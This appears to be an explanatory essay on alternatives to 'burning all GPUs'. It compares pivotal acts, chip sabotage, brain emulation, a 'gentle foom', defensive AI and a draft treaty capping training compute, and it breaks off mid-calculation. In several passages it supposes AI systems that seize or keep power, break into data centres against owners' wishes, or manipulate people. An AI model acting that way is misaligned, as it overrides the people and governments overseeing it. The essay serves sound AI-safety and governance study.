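# Alternatives to Destroying All GPUs: Less Destructive Ways to Halt the Race for AI Computing Power

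## What "burn all GPUs" meant, and what a substitute must achieve

"Burn all GPUs" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky writes about AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most large AI models. Nobody can build a new model that ranks among the most capable without GPUs or very similar chips.

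The example reflects Yudkowsky's pessimism about where AI is heading. He expects developers to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making such a system reliably do what its builders intend. He expects the result to kill everyone. If he is right, one careful company does not help much, because a careless competitor will soon follow and somebody would have to stop it. Destroying the hardware is a crude way to do that. Yudkowsky said he did not advocate it, and other people have proposed milder ways to slow or halt the race for computing power, including treaties, chip monitoring, export controls and threats of sabotage. Whether any of these could replace destroying the GPUs depends on what that act was meant to achieve.

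### A deliberately narrow term

Yudkowsky calls an act of this kind a pivotal act, which he defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He chose that time scale so that an action counts only if it changes humanity's chance of having a long future. He gives curing cancer as an example of an action that does not count. In the race to build AI, the most important pivotal acts are those that stop other people from building a dangerous system.

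Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he kept it narrow because people have a motive to stretch it. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant who would rather write about driverless lorries could argue that lost jobs slow economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if each step is true, the paper would still be one small contribution among many. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a card game in which someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but still not pivotal. To qualify, a card has to stop the game or transform the odds, say from 10% red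 to 90%.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that settles the long-run future, including an AI wiping out humanity. This made it hard to ask simple questions such as how difficult the easiest pivotal act would be, because destroying the world is much easier than saving it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky agreed to reserve the term for good outcomes. The older list of examples gave preventing all hostile superintelligences, even if only for a time, as a clear case, and a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline one. Several of the milder proposals for limiting computing power look much like that borderline case.

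### The argument of 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would be lethal. Points 4 to 7 contain his fullest case for a pivotal act.

In point 4, Yudkowsky answers the suggestion that people could simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. After that, algorithmic progress lets weaker and weaker actors reach the same ability with less computing power. If one developer holds back, everyone else therefore still has a deadline for safety work. Builders must also get alignment right the first time they run a system capable of killing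 everyone.

Building something weak and harmless does not help either (point 5). Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but will not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. When people suggest using AI only for some safe task, usually either the task turns out to need a powerful and dangerous system, or doing it leaves the competitor free to carry on.

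It follows that while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, a single very large action that keeps the rest from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's example in point 6 is burning all GPUs, which he called a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He imagined self-replicating nanomachines that would roam the open world, find every GPU and destroy it while harming nothing else, and he thought this needlessly hard to align. He pointed out that if burning GPUs were the least that would suffice, it would be the correct plan and he could not disown it.

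Yudkowsky chose "burn all GPUs" partly because he could truthfully say he had no intention of doing it. He wanted an example he could disown because he believes that every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics will entertain. He had in mind an act he thought was easier but did not name it, so nobody can check whether it would be easier, safer or less destructive. When he had used the same device earlier, one reader asked whether anybody had ever felt better on hearing that the real idea was merely as extreme as the example. Another answered that it did reassure them, because it marked the discussion as theoretical.

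Point 7 is the strongest of the four claims, and any gentler proposal has to answer it. Yudkowsky holds that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to prevent every other AGI for a year or more, be something people cannot already do without AI, and need only an AI too weak to be dangerous even if its goals were wrong. He thinks no act meets these conditions, and sees no reason why one should. Other developers do not want to be stopped, he argues, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. Overcoming them means relying on a system that can do what those people could not work out for themselves, and such a system is dangerous. His example of an act that would fall short is using GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with well-sourced arguments.

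A defender of this argument had already claimed in 2021 that if a workable pivotal act were within human reach, somebody would have started on it. A critic objected that the same reasoning would rule out every invention before it happened. The defender replied that inventions build on one another with no deadline, whereas a pivotal act has to be achieved with present knowledge before somebody builds AGI. This is fair, but people also leave feasible things undone because they don't want to do them or can't agree to. The argument in point 7 also depends on the opponents staying opposed, because it concerns what a developer with an AI could do to unwilling rivals. If the governments with power over those rivals decided to stop them, nobody would need a superhuman plan for defeating them, and the claim that no weak act exists would have little bearing on whether the stop could work.

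### Why destroying the chips once would fail

In the November 2021 discussion, a critic suggested that launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab (chip factory) on Earth would be a pivotal act that requires no AI. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the fabs, or algorithms would have improved until the surviving GPUs were enough for AGI. The world would then be in a different but not obviously better position.

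The critic's rejoinder has some merit, because for somebody who expects AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, ten extra years is five to twenty times as long as they thought they had to solve alignment. The disagreement is over what people would do with the decade. The delay could be decisive if they used it to solve alignment, but if they spent it rebuilding, they would face the same danger later, with better algorithms and after a recent nuclear attack.

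Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that it would be enough for nanomachines to melt the GPU farms and then keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". In 2022, a reader of the list raised a similar issue, complaining that burning all GPUs was too weak. The reader argued that the public would regard it as an extreme act of terrorism, the police would arrest whoever did it, manufacturers would replace the GPUs, and AI safety would become a taboo subject. Yudkowsky's fuller version of the act addresses these problems. It consists of burning all GPUs in clusters larger than four, preventing any new clusters, and dealing with the reaction of governments and of every interest group that would try to shut the effort down or build new factories in hiding. Another participant said that if Iceland did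 this, it would need a way to keep other countries from bombing its AI project and a way to keep destroying GPUs as new ones appeared. The reader at first suspected that an AI able to do all that safely could almost as easily provide permanent protection against dangerous AI, which would make burning the GPUs unnecessary. By the end of the exchange, the reader was inclined to accept that permanent protection would be a good deal harder, provided the AI could carry out the act without having to model human beings, but still thought that melting the GPUs was a very poor description of something so elaborate.

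Participants in the two discussions found other gaps in the plan. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, though less efficiently. Chip designers could study how the nanomachines identify their targets and design an accelerator that escapes detection. A model's developers could spread the work over many small machines. Yudkowsky's side replied that anyone with such an AI could counter these workarounds with further actions. That is probably true of an AI that powerful, but it again makes the act much larger than "burn all GPUs" suggests. Destroying more kinds of computer closes more of the gaps but does more damage to the supply chains and businesses that depend on those computers.

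The political obstacles are worse. When asked whether the nearest authority would simply seize the team and its AI, Yudkowsky said he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out the act, even if alignment were solved. His best suggestion was an emergency pact between the head of an AI lab and a small state such as Singapore. A participant replied that large states would be very tempted to take the AI from a small one that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has objected that merely intending such an act makes a developer more dangerous to everyone around it.

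On a close reading, "burn all GPUs" has three parts: remove the large clusters, keep anybody from building more, and withstand the political reaction. The last two require most of the effort. A substitute need not destroy any GPUs, provided it addresses rebuilding and political opposition.

Point 4 already outlines a substitute. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by every powerful actor only delays the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned such a halt mainly to show how far off it was. In 2023 he called on governments to bring it about through an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty to do this. The aim stayed the same, but the task passed from a lone developer with a superhuman AI to states using inspectors, customs officers and, as a last resort, armed force.

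### Chips, clusters and calculations

A measure that limits computing power must define what it limits. An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job but are not strictly GPUs, so Yudkowsky's example, taken literally, would leave them intact.

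Training a model means running a vast body of data through chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most AI chips can do both. To train a large model, developers link thousands of chips inside a data centre with very fast connections, so that they work as one machine, called a cluster.

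People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in two ways, by counting chips or by counting calculations. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A chip's speed is so many FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An Nvidia H100, the company's leading chip of 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose that in practice the software keeps it 40% busy. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat smaller than the usual estimates for GPT-4, then takes

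10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

With 10,000 chips that is 29 days. With 1,000 it is more than nine months, and with one chip nearly 800 years. This is why Yudkowsky's version of the act targets clusters and spares isolated GPUs. A limit on the number of chips in a cluster makes a big training run slower but still allows it, while a limit on total FLOP forbids the run no matter how long it takes.

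### How many chips there are, and who has them

By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. About half were Nvidia's, and these supplied more than 66% of the capacity in use. Because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a quarter of the world total, so the whole stock around the end of 2025 was some 20 million, which matches the number of physical chips only by coincidence.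 Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million come from TPUs, so destroying only GPUs would have left Google's TPUs, about a fifth of the world's AI compute, intact.

The stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI found that the amount added each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Between July and September 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

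Destroying the world's AI chips once would set back computing power only briefly if the factories survived. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of the year were less than a year old. If every AI chip had been destroyed that New Year's Eve, production at the 2025 rate would have replaced that computing power in about eighteen months. If production had kept growing as it had since 2024, replacement would have taken well under a year. Bombing the factories would cause a much longer delay, because a single company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, but it would leave the existing 20 million H100-equivalents running.

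Ownership is much less scattered than "GPUs are everywhere" suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The developers of the leading models are mostly tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

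| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five add up to about 6 million, or about 30% of the total. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for something other than building or serving these developers' models, such as running other firms' models on rented machines or choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

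The table also bears on Yudkowsky's guess that five more actors would follow the leader within two years. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A year later, even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 50% more than that. In hardware, then, the other developers were less than a year behind OpenAI, which is closer than Yudkowsky guessed. A developer with as many chips as OpenAI had a year earlier may still not have as good a model. But these numbers give no reason to think that other developers would take long to catch up with a leader who stopped.

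Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and domestic production data. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling and other overheads roughly double that, so 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

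A substitute would be easier to carry out because two governments have authority over most of the world's AI compute, and a handful of companies could say where most of it is. But the 29% that the five big owners do not hold amounted to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times what OpenAI was using. The ownership estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

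### Six questions for any substitute

Anyone proposing a milder alternative to burning GPUs should be able to say who has to agree to it, how soon it could start, how long it would last, what it would stop and what it would leave running, what it would cost, what harm it would do, and whether anyone could reverse it. Yudkowsky's example does badly on most of these criteria, so a substitute could be better without being perfect.

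Burning all GPUs would not require anyone's consent beforehand, but whoever did it would then have to withstand the anger of every government at once. A measure that starts with agreement avoids that anger, but anyone who refuses to agree can continue the race. Its success therefore depends largely on whether it needs the agreement of two governments, twenty, or every firm that can rent a cluster.

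An AI-driven act cannot begin until somebody has built and aligned the kind of system that makes the situation dangerous. Governments can act with the tools they already have, but they are slow, and hardware accumulates while they negotiate. At recent growth rates, the amount of compute to track down and control doubles or triples with each year of talks.

Yudkowsky objected to bombing the chip factories because the halt would not last long enough, and that objection applies at least as strongly to gentler measures. A limit can lapse because people evade it or because governments change their minds. A limit that stays fully in force can also lose its effect if better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with the computing power it still permits.

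Destroying all GPUs would stop both the training of new models and the use of existing ones, because the same chips do both. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, Epoch AI reports, while serving around a billion people. A cap on training would leave existing chatbots running, but it might also miss much of the research it was meant to restrict. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only the remainder went to the final training runs that a cap would most naturally cover.

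The more likely people think the catastrophe is, the more harm they will accept to prevent it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought extinction was nearly certain otherwise. Few governments share that estimate. A measure that needs their support has to be worthwhile to people who put the danger at a few per cent, despite the lost medical and economic benefits, the new powers of surveillance and the chance of a war over enforcement.

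Reversibility matters because the pessimists may be wrong, or may be right and then solve the problem. Yudkowsky's phrase about an unlock implies that somebody will eventually lift the ban. Replacing melted chips would then be slow and expensive, whereas idle ones could be restarted in days. But a government that can restart its data centres that quickly can also do so for a bad reason, and its rivals, knowing this, will be tempted to keep their own ready.

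## Gentler acts that an advanced AI could carry out

People have looked for a weak pivotal act despite Yudkowsky's claim that none exists. Most of them accept that a developer may one day control a very capable AI, and ask what the developer could do with it besides melting other people's GPUs. Suggestions range from tampering with the chips, which is close to Yudkowsky's original example, to a long research and defence effort in which no single act is decisive.

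### Making the chips useless for training

An AI could leave every GPU in place but alter it so that nobody can train a dangerous model on it. Otto Barten, who runs the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, attributes this idea to Yudkowsky. In *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Barten quotes it from memory as "subtly modify all GPUs so no AI can train on them anymore".

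Barten describes no mechanism, but two seem possible. The AI could break into data centres and replace the chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls them, or it could send out tiny machines to change the circuits. In either case, it would have to block training while allowing everything else the chips do, which is hard because training, inference and many scientific calculations consist largely of the same multiplications. A block that was too broad would leave the chips as useless as if the AI had destroyed them, and programmers would get around one that was too narrow by disguising training runs as permitted work.

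An AI that alters GPUs would need to be almost as well aligned as one that burns them. It would have to get into millions of machines whose owners want to keep it out, change one thing and stop there. One reader of Barten's essay had assumed that a pivotal act was for a time when nobody could align a superintelligence. The reply was that somebody must already be able to align it well enough for this one task, or everybody dies at once. Altering the chips would do less damage than burning them, since owners would keep their property and whoever altered the chips could presumably change them back. Manufacturers could also install restrictions openly, without an advanced AI.

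Other developers would soon notice their training runs failing and order new chips, so the AI would have to keep altering chips as they left the factory. Barten concludes that any such act has an unstated second half, in which the AI suppresses humanity forever to stop it from making GPUs. "Forever" is too strong, since Yudkowsky wanted the halt to last only until somebody solved alignment. But Barten is right that altering chips would require ongoing enforcement just as much as melting them would.

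### Thousands of emulated thinkers

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave a different example in 2022. A developer would use AGI to build whole-brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to think as those people do. The developer would then run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. Bensinger thought this might make it realistic to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property.

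Having an AI develop human emulations is attractive because people, or copies of people, would make the decisions afterwards. But the AI must be capable enough to finish the science quickly, and its operators must be able to tell whether the emulations are genuine. One critic found the idea much more reasonable than burning GPUs but asked how the copies would find every AI project and how they would stop one. The critic also doubted that an AI able to produce emulations would come before one able to cause a catastrophe.

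Brain emulation is still far off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation matches a system's behavior, while an emulation does this by reproducing the internal causes of that behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was absent. To build an emulation, researchers must record the activity of living neurons, map the brain's wiring after death and fit a computer model to both.

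Researchers cannot yet do all of this for any animal. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and the best recordings capture half of them in a worm held still. Wiring maps have advanced faster. Researchers have completed several for adult fruit flies, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map within a budget of $100 billion. It also identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

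A large simulation can hide that shortage. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. It did not reproduce any particular person's brain, because the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

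A related problem is that a virtual fly's lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, although its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. Two weeks later, The Transmitter reported, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had trained a network built on a worm's wiring, not a fly's, to steer a digital fly's body. In September people used a new wiring map to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. The corresponding danger with a human emulation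 is that it could talk like a trusted adviser but reason differently from that person.

Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though the date could be off by decades. AGI would shorten that, but living tissue limits how much. According to one rough estimate from 2026, learning how neurons change over time would take three to twelve months, because each lab-grown batch needs one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months. Scanning the human brain would take two to four more and would destroy it, so the person chosen would have to die first. The whole process might take six months if almost everything worked the first time, but more probably over a year.

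Running the copies would be expensive too. By the same estimate, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and run at up to five times human speed. If each needed 20,000, the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025 would support 87 emulations, and a thousand would use all the computing power in the world. Each would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, so an hour of its thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. Ordinary staff with good software could do much of the monitoring for far less. The plan also depends on the hardware that Yudkowsky's act would destroy. The chips for a single emulation could instead complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two weeks.

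Timing is the most serious difficulty. Rivals less than a year behind the leader would keep working while the neurons matured, so emulations would be ready in time only if something else had already stopped the competition. Developing them might be a good use of that pause.

### A demonstration, followed by a shutdown

Barten himself proposes a "gentle foom", which needs no enforcer. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind almost at once. In a gentle foom, an aligned AI shows that it can do this. It hurts nobody and tries hard not to break laws or damage property. It tells people that AI could destroy them and that they can prevent this by regulating AI and hardware. Then it switches itself off and leaves the decision to them.

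Barten's proposal requires less agreement about values than most plans for a superintelligence. He does not want developers to give an AI any particular set of values, including their own, because it would end up imposing them on people who disagree. His AI has to respect a few limits and then give up its power, but these requirements are still demanding. A misaligned system that had just become the most capable agent on Earth would have strong reasons to keep its power, and nobody could force it to give that power up. The AI would also have to inform people without manipulating them, and they might be unable to tell whether it was doing so. Although the AI's actions would be gentler, the proposal relies on a system as dangerous as the one that would burn the GPUs.

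Once the AI is gone, only governments can stop other developers. Barten's proposal relies on them wanting to. This is its best feature, because Yudkowsky's argument assumes rivals who do not want to be stopped. However, the demonstration might have the opposite effect, because it would prove that superintelligence is possible and that at least one developer can make it obey. A government could reasonably decide to build its own superintelligence before a rival did, or to seize the files from which the developer could restart the first one. After the atomic bombings of 1945, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. A convincing warning about AI might work better because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could escape from the people who build it, but that is not assured.

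Much of the benefit may also be available without rapid AI self-improvement. Barten says his organisation and many others already try to deliver the same message. An advanced AI would add proof, but a developer could supply some proof by showing officials what a much weaker system can do under controlled conditions.

### Reducing the danger without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to Yudkowsky's list in June 2022. He agreed with much of it but thought the search for an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing evidence of what unaligned systems would do, and using up "free energy". He used that term for the easy opportunities, such as insecure computers and unclaimed profits, that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to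 grow explosively.

None of these jobs requires an AI that can defeat the rest of the world. People can check a proposed training method or software patch before they rely on it, and one mistake need not be fatal. Alignment still has to keep up as the systems improve, but it can do so in stages, which is much less demanding than having to trust a single superintelligence with one enormous task.

Christiano's approach is weakest against a developer who ignores it, because it does not forcibly stop anyone. A careless company might adopt safer methods if they were cheap, and regulators shown good evidence might compel it to. If it built a dangerous system anyway, that system would face defenders with AIs of about the same strength. Yudkowsky would call this approach another sponge, meaning that it is harmless but would not stop Facebook. He would be right if one system could jump far ahead of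 all the others within weeks, because the defenders' AIs would then be obsolete. If progress is steadier, no newcomer gets such a lead, and many modest defences could together provide strong protection.

Several aligned AIs could also be dangerous to one another. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them. If AGI spreads, he argues, their owners face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking even though all would be better off at peace. They play it only once, because whoever attacks first can hide while its AI improves itself and its weapons, and so probably wins. Herd therefore expects the first group with AGI to attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. His conclusion depends on a first strike that leaves nobody able to retaliate. Christiano's defensive work is meant to make such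 a strike fail, and neither he nor Herd has shown whether it would succeed.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misjudged the politics. He argued that a developer strong enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate anything else too, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He conceded that persuading governments to impose the restrictions themselves would be a historically unusual success, but he thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky's odds of survival implied.

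### Who should be able to stop the others

Andrew Critch had made a related case earlier in 2022 against companies even planning a pivotal act. Such a company would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would distrust it and avoid working with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect newcomers with different opinions of disloyalty. If it acquired a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before someone shut them down. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that an executive who hires people prepared to violate other companies' boundaries has to wonder whether one of them will steal the AI on a thumb drive.

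Staff change jobs and talk, so rival laboratories would also learn that this one meant to wreck their equipment. They would fear for their safety, hurry to reach AGI first and take more risks on the way. This harm would begin years before anyone carried out the plan, and would occur even if nobody ever did.

Critch also found a gap in the reasoning behind such plans. Their supporters argue that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them eventually will. They conclude that the first group must use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, except that he would have the second say "if the world lets other projects continue". The conclusion then no longer follows. Somebody has to stop the dangerous projects, but they don't have to be a company, and they don't have to use AGI or wait until the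 last minute. Before reaching AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

Critch thought humanity should develop the means to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. Devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse can wreck electronics with less harm to bystanders than bombs. He objected to AI developers building and holding such devices. Police forces and armies also hold dangerous powers, but under rules that their rivals did not write in secret.

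Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of a large change. He imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters, installed them in their own territory and secured their own networks. Critch thought a process would be safer, because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people, though he did not promise that it would succeed.

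Yudkowsky asked under the post who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. Another reader pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse weapon may still need an explosive charge, so a false alarm could amount to a missile strike, possibly on another country's soil. A third thought that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack. These are good objections to the immune system, but Critch had offered it only to illustrate how institutions could divide the work. His argument depends on institutions agreeing, not on pulse weapons. Yudkowsky had challenged that too when Critch first proposed relying on outsiders,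 telling him to try getting gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous) banned, since that should be vastly simpler.

Bensinger's reply to Critch was more sympathetic. He welcomed the idea of a process and said that everyone should obviously choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. But he did not want people to rule out acts before considering them. Plans with many participants tend to gain extra steps, which hide flaws and cause delay, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without that delay. In his view, a company that rejects pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may become more likely to suffer one. Similarly, when American regulators held up Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but far more people came to harm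 for lack of testing. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should not make the subject shameful to discuss.

Bensinger wants researchers to be free to study drastic options, and Critch does not want AI companies to intend them. A government could meet most of both concerns by funding the research and forbidding the companies to act on it. The two would still disagree about how progress happens. Another participant told Bensinger that people who expect AI to advance in sudden leaps also tend to look for rescue in a sudden leap. That participant put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger answered that he thought survival depended on a very specific solution, probably some pivotal act, and that he was not gambling on a dramatic move for its own sake.

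One of Critch's readers described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and an all-powerful ruler would need no AI. Altered chips and emulations are near the technical end of that range. Yudkowsky's claim still applies to them, because an AI able to impose or invent them in time would be dangerous if its goals were wrong. Barten's AI is just as dangerous, although it leaves governments to stop other developers. Christiano's approach is the only one of the four that could work with AIs weak enough to be fairly safe. The claim doesn't apply to it because it doesn't guarantee that every other developer will stop. Getting that guarantee without a dangerous AI would require governments to stop the developers themselves.

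## An international agreement to cap AI training

The most detailed plan for governments to stop the developers comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Governments that signed it would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, put nearly all AI chips under supervision and ban research that would weaken those limits. The chips would not be destroyed, and people could keep using existing models.

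The MIRI team does not expect governments to adopt the text soon, and it calls its numbers best guesses. It wanted a detailed proposal ready in case leaders became alarmed enough to ask for one.

The plan depends on the United States and China acting together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free to continue, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore have to lead a coalition strong enough to bind or restrain the rest of the world.

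### Who would decide

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The Council would act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of registering chips, supervising training and proposing changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

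Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues think Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories much as it already accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

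### Three limits on training

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between those limits, they would need permission. They would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, even if the developer were a French university. The Technical Body could presume approval for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, or even permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for them.

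Existing models need a different rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, so the draft restricts how much people may improve them. It limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP.

The main ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the permitted computing power to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing power it took, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low ceiling partly for that reason and partly because algorithms will have improved by the time any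 treaty takes effect.

### Why the draft also limits clusters

A ceiling on total FLOP would be hard to enforce by itself, because a large cluster could exceed it before anyone noticed. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The draft would therefore also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many, but very few individuals do.

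Suppose somebody uses the largest cluster that needs no registration. Sixteen H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and busy 40% of the time, together perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

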